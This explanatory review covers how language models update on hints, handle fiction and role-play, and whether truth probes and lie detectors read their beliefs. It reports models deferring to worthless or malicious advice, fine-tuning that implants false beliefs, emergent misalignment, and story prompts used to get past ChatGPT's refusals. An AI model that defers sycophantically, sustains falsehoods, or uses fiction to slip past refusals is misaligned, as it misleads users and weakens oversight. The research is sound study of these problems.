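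If the prompt gives a source's accuracy as a number, we can calculate exactly how much weight the source should get. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* with four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt describes a predictor that is correct with probability r and otherwise picks uniformly at random among the three wrong options. The prompt then reports the predictor's choice.

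Take r = 75% and suppose that the predictor chose D. If D is correct, the predictor had a 75% chance of choosing it. If D is wrong, the predictor had a 25% chance of making an error and a one in three chance of landing on D, which gives 8.3%. The choice of D is nine times as likely if D is correct, so it should multiply the odds of D by nine. On the scale of natural log odds, this adds ln 9, or 2.20. In general, the log odds should change by

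ln(r / ((1 − r)/3)) = ln(3r / (1 − r))

A model that gave D a probability of 40% before the hint had odds of 2 to 3. The hint should raise them to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If r is 25%, the predictor is no better than chance, so the formula gives zero and the probability should stay at 40%. If r is below 25%, the hint should count against D.

Guo and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers to each question, with and without the hint, from small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Both are post-trained models that reason in writing before they answer. These are the average changes in log odds:

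| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Both models moved towards a predictor's advice even when its stated accuracy was no better than chance. In the example that starts at 40%, Gemma's average change would raise the probability of D to 77%, and Qwen's would raise it to 91%. With a stated accuracy of 75%, the figures would be 78% and 95%, against the correct 86%. Qwen's change is almost exactly right at a stated accuracy of 95%, but this looks like a coincidence. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct change grows by 5.89, while Qwen's grows by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. The models responded mainly to D being suggested, and much less to the predictor's stated accuracy.

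Vaguer descriptions of the source gave similar results. When the prompt attributed the hint to a professor, a friend or a dog, the professor had the most influence, but the friend and the dog had almost the same influence. The dog's opinion raised the log odds by at least 2 on average in Gemma and Qwen, which multiplies the odds by seven or more. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log odds by about 0.44.

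The models updated by the wrong amount, but they did follow Bayes' rule in one respect. Under the rule, evidence of a fixed strength changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the prior probability. The models' average change in log odds was about the same whether they had given the option a low or a high probability beforehand, at least between 10% and 90%.

One objection is that the benchmark assumes that a model accepts the description of the predictor. People seldom report a worthless prediction, so a reader might reasonably suspect that the hint is more informative than the prompt indicates. That could explain a small rise in the log odds of D at a stated accuracy of 25%. It is a less plausible explanation for the result at a stated accuracy of zero, where the hint rules D out but the log odds still rose by 1.7 in Gemma and 2.0 in Qwen. Both models could use negative evidence when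 it was stated directly. When the prompt included a professor's opinion that the answer was *not* D, the log odds fell by 1.5 in Gemma and 3.1 in Qwen.

Post-training may be the cause. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one not, and it learned to disregard the uninformative one. They then rewarded it equally for following either source's suggestions. Afterwards it also moved towards the uninformative source's suggestions, though less than towards the informative source's. Real post-training might have a similar effect if it rewards agreement with the user, but this experiment cannot show that it did in Gemma or Qwen.

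The base models that Imran and colleagues tested erred in the other direction, changing their log odds by less than half as much as Bayes' rule required. The evidence given to those models was a remark about a speaker's tastes rather than a hint with a stated accuracy, so the two results are not directly comparable. Researchers would have to run Guo and colleagues' prompts on the base versions of the same models to learn how much of the deference to worthless advice existed before post-training.

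## What do fiction and role-play do to the probability of a false claim?

A novelist who writes a false sentence is not making a false claim, as an unreliable source would be. *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (Searle, 1975) explains the difference by comparing a newspaper report with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. The reporter wrote that a group of officials had rejected an idea of President Nixon's. This assertion committed her to its truth, and readers could fault her if she had no evidence for it or did not believe it. Murdoch wrote that a Second Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White was pottering in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916. If no such man existed, she was neither mistaken nor lying, because she only pretended to assert this and did not intend to deceive anyone. Her words keep their ordinary meanings, but the conventions of fiction suspend the usual commitment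 to their truth.

Fiction suspends only some of an author's commitments to the truth. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake in describing a detective who never lived, but he would have made one if he had sent Sherlock Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route. What counts as a mistake also depends on genre. A character in *Slaughterhouse-Five* can reach an invisible planet in a microsecond, but it would be a mistake to have Holmes do the same.

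Searle also argues that whether a text is fiction depends on the author's intentions, not on any property of the text. Ryan (2019), in *Truth of fiction versus truth in fiction*, similarly treats fiction as a matter of framing, citing James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces*. The book first appeared as a memoir, and Oprah Winfrey withdrew her endorsement when its fabrications came to light. Bookshops now sell it as a novel, so the fabrications no longer count as a fault.

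A base model has only the text, so it has to infer from clues whether the text is fiction, as it infers any other source. If Searle is right, these clues can never be conclusive, but they can be strong. For example, a text that begins with "Once upon a time" is unlikely to be a news report.

### What stays true in a story

Readers of Conan Doyle assume that Holmes has two kidneys without needing to be told. To explain why, Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, considered the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. He proposed that a claim is true in the story if it is true in those of these worlds that differ least from ours. Ryan (1980), in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure*, gave the corresponding rule for readers, who picture a story's world as the closest possible to the reality they know. *Possible Worlds*, an entry in a handbook of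 narrative theory, illustrates this *principle of minimal departure* with a winged horse, which readers imagine as an ordinary horse in every respect except for the wings.

If writers follow the same rule as readers, we can derive what a good predictor of text should do. Let d be the probability that the author has changed the fact in question. When the subject comes up in the story, the probability that the text asserts a claim about it is

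P(claim | story) = (1 − d) × P(claim | fact unchanged) + d × P(claim | fact changed)

The probability is about the same as in non-fiction by the same writer when d is close to zero, and depends only on the changed world when d is close to one. A good predictor should therefore change its probabilities only for claims that the story affects, directly or by implication.

Suppose that in a novel, a woman called Ines takes off her helmet on the Moon and breathes the air. Later, a child asks a teacher three questions. The table gives invented probabilities that the teacher answers "yes".

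| Question | Fact unchanged | Fact changed | d | In the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people breathe on the Moon without a spacesuit? | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Does the Moon orbit the Earth? | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Is the sky on the Moon black by day? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The story changes the answer to the question about breathing, with a small allowance for the chance that Ines was dreaming. It doesn't change the answer about the Moon's orbit. The question about the sky is harder to answer, because air would scatter sunlight and make the sky bright, but the author may not have thought of this. The figure of 0.93 can be perfectly calibrated to the text, although a forecast calibrated to the facts would be close to zero.

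Lewis allowed the comparison to start from either the actual world or the world as the storyteller's community believes it to be. A text predictor should start from the community's beliefs, because a storyteller who thinks that the Sun circles the Earth will write accordingly. Its predictions about anything the story does not change should therefore reflect the misconceptions of the people who write such stories.

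A story's genre can also affect the probability of a claim. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, gives the example of Scrulch, a dragon who breathes fire even if his own tale hardly mentions it, because readers combine that tale with others about dragons. A model trained on many such tales should also assign a high probability to the claim that Scrulch breathes fire.

### When the model plays a part

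In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show which answers change when a model plays a role, though they did not design their experiments to test minimal departure. Their main model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, so the results are indirect evidence about base models.

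They asked it yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" was correct half the time. Some were about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. They asked the questions with no earlier text and after three kinds of conversation:

- In the "opposite day" conversation, the user tells the model to give the opposite of the real answer, and two examples of reversed answers follow.
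- In the consciousness conversation, which comes from earlier research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious.
- In the chakras conversation, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends by describing itself as a god.

Gemma had not written its side of these conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed them as if it had. Its accuracy afterwards was:

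| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras conversation had roughly the effect that minimal departure predicts. It reversed the answers about chakras and barely affected those about general science. Accuracy on questions about the model's identity fell by 27 points, which makes sense because the model had just called itself a god. It fell by only 3 points after the consciousness conversation, in which the model had not called itself a god.

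A model without the knowledge would guess and get about half of these questions right, so the scores of 0% and 11.8% do not mean that the model had lost the knowledge. On opposite day, the instruction applied to every question, and the model gave the reverse of the true answer to 88.2% of the general ones. It could do this only by distinguishing true answers from false ones.

The results do not match the prediction exactly. Accuracy on general facts fell by 4 points after both role-played conversations, although neither was about general science. Accuracy measures only which answers were right, so a probability that fell from 0.51 to 0.49 would count the same as one that fell from 0.99 to 0.01. The set of questions about chakras may have been small, since 77.8% could be as few as 7 correct answers out of 9. The questions about consciousness have less certain answers, which is why Lampinen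 and colleagues added the chakras conversation.

### The margin score

Lampinen and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations. They added "Yes" or "No" to each question themselves and recorded the activations while the model processed that word. This let them compare the true and the false answer to every question, whichever one the model would have given. They then fitted a logistic regression to general questions. For a question q and an answer a, it produces a score φ(q, a), the estimated log odds that the answer is factual. They summarised these scores as a margin:

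margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1.5, the question adds −2.5. The margin is positive when the true answers look more factual to the classifier overall, and negative when the false answers do. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, which is useful because the consciousness conversation made all answers look somewhat less factual.

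When Lampinen and colleagues fitted the classifier only to questions with no earlier text, opposite day reversed its margin. The margin of a similar classifier for ethical questions also reversed. They suspected that the classifier had learned to detect the answer an assistant is expected to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples and refitted it, so that it had to identify true answers even when the model was supposed to give false ones.

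With this stricter classifier, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same through both role-played conversations, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The pattern was similar in all the layers where the classifier worked reliably. So the role-play changed the model's internal representation of the claims it touched, as well as its answers. This result doesn't show whether the model still represents the truth about those claims in some other way.

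The representation could also change back quickly. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues ended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. This moved the margin for chakras much of the way back but did not make it positive. It also unexpectedly reduced the margin for general questions, although accuracy on those stayed at about 95%. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing rather than a deeper change in what it knows.

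They checked the result in several other ways:

- A consciousness conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies had a similar effect to the replayed one.
- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals and the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed, either because of its size or because it makes less use of the conversation.
- Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the questions about consciousness too poorly for a test of the longer conversations.
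- Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labelled answers, often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general questions.

They also tried steering the model by changing its activations just before it answered. A change that made "yes" more likely with no earlier text also did so after the consciousness conversation, but it made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation.

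### Playing a speaker and telling a story

Stories had a much weaker effect than role-played conversations. Lampinen and colleagues created two conversations in which the user asks the model for a science-fiction story, gets one, and then asks questions. The margin barely moved after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a conscious language model named Gemma.

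This does not contradict minimal departure, because the questions may fall outside the story. Searle separates statements made within a fiction from serious statements and from statements about the fiction. A user who asks whether anything lives inside the Sun, just after a story in which something does, could be asking about the story or about the real Sun. Let q be the probability that the question belongs to the fiction. Then

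P(yes) = q × P(yes | inside the fiction) + (1 − q) × P(yes | outside it)

When asked about breathing on the Moon, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.93 inside the novel and 0.01 outside it. If q is the probability that the question belongs to the fiction, the overall probability of "yes" is 0.84 when q is 0.9 and about 0.06 when q is 0.05. In a role-played conversation, q should be high because the character who has just spoken also answers the question. After a finished story, q should be low because the storyteller has stopped pretending and the next question is probably serious.

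Searle's account of narration also supports this distinction. In a third-person novel, the author pretends to make assertions, whereas in the Holmes stories Conan Doyle pretends to *be* Dr Watson making them. A model in a role-played conversation is in a position like Conan Doyle's, because it has to predict what a particular speaker would say next.

A speaker can also be wrong about the world of the story. Lewis discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, an old stockman who boasts that he is the best at everything. Dave is lying even within the story, so his boasts are false both there and in the real world. A good predictor of his next line should still predict another boast. Role-play can change more answers than storytelling, because a crank or a liar may be wrong about things the plot doesn't change.

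However, the results have other possible explanations. The experiment tested only two stories, and only the one about a conscious model shared its subject with a role-played conversation. The stories and conversations also differed in how often the model had spoken in character. Post-training may also have taught Gemma to return to factual answers after finishing a story. A base model might be more likely to treat the next question as part of the story, since a page that begins as a story usually continues as one. Researchers could test this by giving a base model the same story twice, once with the question asked by a character and once with it in a reader's quiz after the ending.

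### Does fiction leak into factual answers?

Fiction could affect a base model's factual answers through its training data as well as through the prompt, because base models learn from large numbers of novels. Some of this influence is desirable. For example, a model can learn real geography from Conan Doyle's stories because their London is mostly the real London. Ryan learned a good deal about medieval theology from Umberto Eco's novel *The Name of the Rose*, but warns that nobody could cite a novel for such facts in a history book. The influence is harmful when a model treats an invented fact as a real one.

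People usually keep fiction and reality separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a popular psychological theory that people engaged in make-believe keep a model of the imaginary world separate from their model of reality. The imaginary model can also contain real beliefs, but people do not act on its contents as they would on ordinary beliefs. Lewis warns that fiction can still spread error, for example when readers trust a mistaken author.

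If every document that contains a false claim first labels it as false, a language model can minimise log loss on those documents by expecting the claim only after the label. But its loss on them would be no higher if it also expected the claim elsewhere. Whether it does depends on how training generalises and on what the rest of the corpus contains.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents written as if a false claim were true, which can make a model treat the claim as fact. Adding clear signs that the documents were false weakened this effect, but the reduction was substantial only for egregious claims. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, but during training they either failed to use this ability or absorbed the claims anyway.

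A stronger frame prevented the leakage. It began each training example with a summary of the false claims, a statement that they were false and an instruction to pretend that they were true. When the researchers later removed this introduction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. One possible reason is that the model could use the summary to predict the document, so training put less pressure on the model to store the claims in its parameters. A short disclaimer doesn't include the claims, so the model still has to learn them.

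These documents imitated factual writing, which would make their claims easier to absorb, and they concentrated on a few claims. An ordinary novel, by contrast, has many signs of fiction, and most of its inventions concern people and events that other documents never mention. The result shows that a model that can recognise a false document may still learn the wrong thing from it, but not how much ordinary fiction affects a model's factual claims.

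*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) attempts the reverse, making a model treat a false statement in its prompt like something it learned in pretraining. The training documents covered many invented facts, and each document began with its fact inside a special tag. After training, putting a new fact inside the tag worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the model on that fact in some tests, but fell short in others. The effect kept growing with the number of facts used in training. A model can therefore learn to treat whatever follows a certain label as true, just as it can learn that "Once upon a time" introduces something made up.

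### Stories set in the future

Fiction might also make some answers more accurate. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, tested whether stories set in the future improve forecasts. Despite the title, they used the chat assistants ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The models' training data officially ended in September 2021, and in mid-2023 the researchers asked them about events of late 2021 and 2022. They either asked directly for a prediction or asked for a scene set after the event in which a character mentions the outcome. Two research assistants collected 100 answers to each prompt from each model.

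Direct questions about the 2022 Academy Awards produced poor predictions, often worse than random guessing. In its stories, ChatGPT-4 named the correct winners in the four acting categories between 42% of the time (Jessica Chastain for Best Actress) and 100% of the time (Will Smith for Best Actor), but it did not predict Best Picture correctly.

Pham and Cunningham asked the model for a speech in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, listed past inflation and unemployment month by month. The actual unemployment rates fell within the range of the invented ones. The invented inflation figures were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. Telling the model about Russia's invasion of Ukraine made its figures less accurate. When the speaker was an anonymous professor instead of Powell, the figures were rarely right for inflation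 and mostly wrong for unemployment.

The comparison does not show that stories improve a model's knowledge of the future. ChatGPT refused to answer the direct questions about the economy, so the story may only have got around a refusal. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had restricted direct predictions. They also found that ChatGPT-4 would not suggest a diagnosis for a set of symptoms but would write a scene in which a doctor did. Such refusals come from post-training, so getting around them gives no reason to expect the same gain in a base model.

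The perfect score for Will Smith is also suspicious. Nothing known in September 2021 could have justified certainty about an award six months later. The model may have been overconfident and lucky, or its training data may have included some later text. To rule out later text, Pham and Cunningham asked about basketball results, lottery numbers and the highest-grossing films of early 2022, and the models failed on all of them. But Smith slapped a presenter on stage shortly before he received the award, so even a small amount of later text would have been more likely to mention his win than a lottery number.

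*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), published a few months before this experiment, gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that a model that has never seen text from the future may not try to predict it. GPT-3.5 seemed to write as if in the present even when told to do otherwise, and possibly treated text about the future as fiction. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If training ends in September 2021, the training documents set in October 2022 are nearly all stories, forecasts or mistakes, so that date on a speech is strong evidence that the writer is making up the figures. Such a writer would choose numbers that seem plausible at the time of writing, which may be why Powell's inflation figures were closer to what consumers expected than to what happened.

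## Does the model still represent the truth while it voices a falsehood?

A model that plays a flat-earther will claim that the Earth is flat. It may still represent the Earth's real shape and only predict what the character would say, or its representation may have changed along with its answers. The text is the same in both cases, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations.

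### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. To build one, researchers run statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa" through the model. For each statement, they record the activations in one layer, often at the last token, as a list of numbers h. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b for which

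p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and w·h + b measures how far along it a statement lies.

Marks and Tegmark showed in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) that large language models represent truth approximately as one such direction. The same direction separates true statements from false ones across subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "2 + 2 = 4" and "The capital city of France is Rome", which fall on opposite sides of a single dividing plane. A probe that had only memorised facts about cities could not separate true from false arithmetic.

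A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to separate the true statements from the false ones. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes, or that the probe detects truth. True statements tend to be more probable as text and closer to what an assistant would say. If these properties always go together in the probe's training statements, it may have learned any of them. In role-play they don't always go together. When a flat-earther is speaking, for example, the false claim is the more probable one.

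### Looking for knowledge without labels

Labels also limit a probe to what researchers already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and removes the average difference between the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. It then trains a probe to minimise this loss, summed over all questions:

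[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The squared difference penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to one, and the minimum penalises a probe that assigns both answers a probability of about 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model's knowledge should obey the laws of probability and that few other features would.

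Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe that tracks any yes/no property of the questions can do as well as one that tracks knowledge. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also tested what training finds.

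The researchers mainly used Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, and the words "I think it is" followed by "positive" or "negative". Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations still formed subgroups according to the real sentiment, so the model represented both. The methods found the more prominent one.

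This result makes sense for a base model. If everyone copies Alice, then whoever says "I think it is" will probably agree with her, so the probes had found how the text was likely to continue. In another experiment, the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the contrast-consistent probes learned her opinion on the questions that attitude affected. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

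### Why would a model learn a truth direction?

Log loss doesn't directly reward truth, so a truth direction needs an explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page has just called the moon landing a hoax, a model that recognises this as false can assign a higher probability to the page also calling the Earth flat. This explanation resembles the truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't require reliable writers to share a style.

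Their evidence from real text is weak. In a corpus of news articles, 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event without making a false claim.

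Their toy model gives a clearer account of how a truth direction could form. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, a model that knows which kind of sequence it is reading saves

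H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the last token. That is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The network first memorises the correct attributes. When it then processes a subject and an attribute, it adds the vectors it has stored for each. These partly cancel if the two match, so the sum is shorter for a true pair than for a false one. Layer normalisation then rescales every sum to the same length, which amplifies the rest of the signal after a true pair. As a result, the network predicts the second attribute confidently after a true pair and spreads probability more evenly after a false one. The rescaling also makes true and false pairs linearly separable. In a version with 99% true sequences, memorisation took about 1,000 training batches and the truth direction appeared after about 7,500.

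Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the pretrained Llama 3 8B on sentences about which languages people speak. The probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a vector that pointed from the average false statement to the average true one tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This suggests that the vector's direction affects what the model writes and is not just information that a probe can extract.

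However, each sequence in the toy model is either entirely true or entirely random, so a probe on such a network can't distinguish "this claim is true" from "this document is reliable". When a careful writer makes one mistake, the document is reliable but the claim is false. "True" here also means only that the attribute is frequent for that subject in training, so a popular enough misconception would count as true.

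### Fifteen historical personas

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether role-play moves claims along the truth direction. They mainly used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and repeated key tests on Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 historical personas were ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

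For each persona they had another model write 120 false claims that the persona would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Both groups are false today, so a difference between them reflects the persona's beliefs. The researchers induced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge.
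- Up to 32 questions with first-person answers gave biographical facts without naming the person.
- Fine-tuning used 300 replies written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on the character's descriptions of itself.

They compared these with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other areas too. They fitted the probe to 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They fitted a new probe for each model whose weights had changed.

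They also tested behaviour. They put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether it defended the claim. A separate follow-up question tested whether it would reason from the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Shift of false claims towards true | Defended when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
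| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable. The shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, but the 56% covers 13 categories of false claims, including ordinary factual ones. Misaligned models defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, even where the probe score had hardly changed. The 0.124 for Open Character Training seems to be the difference between the shifts for believed and rejected claims, not the shift for believed claims alone.

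The persona fine-tuning result is the most informative about role-play. The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, yet the character's false beliefs scored only 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for true claims from the same period. The models defended the period's true claims 64.9% of the time, its false beliefs 14.2%, and claims the persona would have rejected 0.5%. A perfect imitation of Darwin would defend the aether about as readily as his correct beliefs, because Darwin couldn't know which of his beliefs later science would overturn. So the models' modern knowledge affected what they said in character.

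Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona training points the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment changes its view of the world. The training data could also explain the difference, because the bad medical advice consisted largely of false claims, whereas the persona data consisted of answers to general questions such as "Who are you?" A control with the same number of examples, written in the voice of Ada Lovelace, still moved claims less than the bad advice did (0.17 against 0.44 in Llama with about 7,000 examples), but it did not match the share of false claims. An experiment with insecure code is stronger evidence for their view. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on it raised the score of historical denial by 0.23, although the code contains no claims about history.

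### Is the role-play really shallow?

Putting a model in character lowered the probe's scores for false claims in general, but with every method Sturgeon and colleagues used to induce a persona, it lowered them less for claims the persona believed. In Llama the difference was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.93 with fine-tuning, 0.56 with Open Character Training and 0.46 with 32 biographical facts. With prompting and with fine-tuning, it was positive for all 15 personas. These results complicate the researchers' summary of their findings, which is that role-play is shallow.

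These figures appear to be raw probe scores, which are log odds, so a gap of 0.86 does not mean that a claim moved 86% of the way from false to true. The choice of scale matters a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, a retrained probe in the same layer found a gap of −0.03 for persona fine-tuning, which is practically zero, and 0.20 for Open Character Training. Role-play therefore leaves a trace of the persona's beliefs in the activations, but the size of that trace is uncertain, and the false claims still score well below the true ones.

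Some of the trace may come from the setting rather than the person. In one comparison, 32 facts about the right person gave a gap of 0.88, facts from the other personas gave 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts gave about 0.35. These figures seem to come from layer 30, where the probe was no better than chance at separating true from false statements in chat format, so they are weak evidence for or against this explanation. The main results come from layer 56, where the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time.

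The small shifts contrast with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that, after a role-played conversation, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones on their probe. The two studies used different models, and a long conversation may have a larger effect than a system prompt. They also fitted their probes to different material, and that choice can determine the result.

### Probes that follow the persona

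von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on falsehoods that models had produced themselves. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant.

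Every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could do well on these answers just by detecting the system prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. For some of the probes, the table shows how often they ranked a true answer above a false one in Llama, with 0.5 being chance.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
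|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The proposed replacement | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property, to find out what the probes had learned. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, above "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test in Llama, so they were mostly tracking whether the answer followed the instruction. The exception ranked answers in the wrong order on other tests. In the likelihood test, a game rewards false answers until the model predicts one.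 In the persona test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. Several probes failed one or both of the last two tests.

The proposed replacement is also a logistic regression on simple facts, but its training data add questions with a system prompt such as "No matter the question, always answer with No." Each question appears with both possible answers, and the label depends only on which is correct. When the instruction calls for the false answer, that answer both follows it and is far more probable, so the probe can't rely on obedience or probability to identify the correct answer. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar when they refitted their classifier with opposite-day examples.

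The replacement scored at least 0.90 on average in all three models, with either arrangement of the prompts. So the activations contained enough information to identify the true answer even while the model was in character. The replacement's perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are less surprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove those shortcuts.

Fiction was the hardest case. When both answers came after the persona prompt, the replacement scored 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Gemma 3 27B for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that the training text describes such fictional worlds so thoroughly that facts about them are entangled with facts about reality. There are probably other shortcuts too. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe built on "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 after the shared persona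 prompt.

### Is role-play lying?

Whether these probes should flag a flat-earther's answer depends on what counts as a lie. Liars' Bench, a test set for lie detectors by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. Examples are easier to find under this definition because it doesn't require an intention to deceive, but identifying them requires knowing what the model believes.

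Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that role-play makes it hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. An actor knowingly says false things without trying to deceive the audience, and a model in a fictional scenario may be doing the same. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the part of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, its reply included stage directions about the agent's posture and voice, which looks more like writing a scene than trying to mislead someone.

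They see two ways to classify such text, and find neither fully satisfactory. The first is to count everything a knowing role-player says as false, even when the character tells the truth. The second is to not call fiction false at all, which Searle's account of pretended assertion supports.

A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case a false statement may be sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They didn't have this difficulty when the prompt said to *pretend* to be Qwen. In the fictional scenarios, a request to stop role-playing almost always brought back the Gemini identity. How easily a model gives up a claim is therefore some evidence about whether it was playing a part, but not conclusive evidence, because a model sustaining a lie might also refuse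 to give it up.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant, whatever persona is speaking. They chose this definition because a false answer may harm a user whether or not the model meant to deceive. The definition is sensible for a detector of false content, but it classifies every faithful portrayal of a flat-earther as lying. It also can't apply to a base model, which has no default assistant to compare against.

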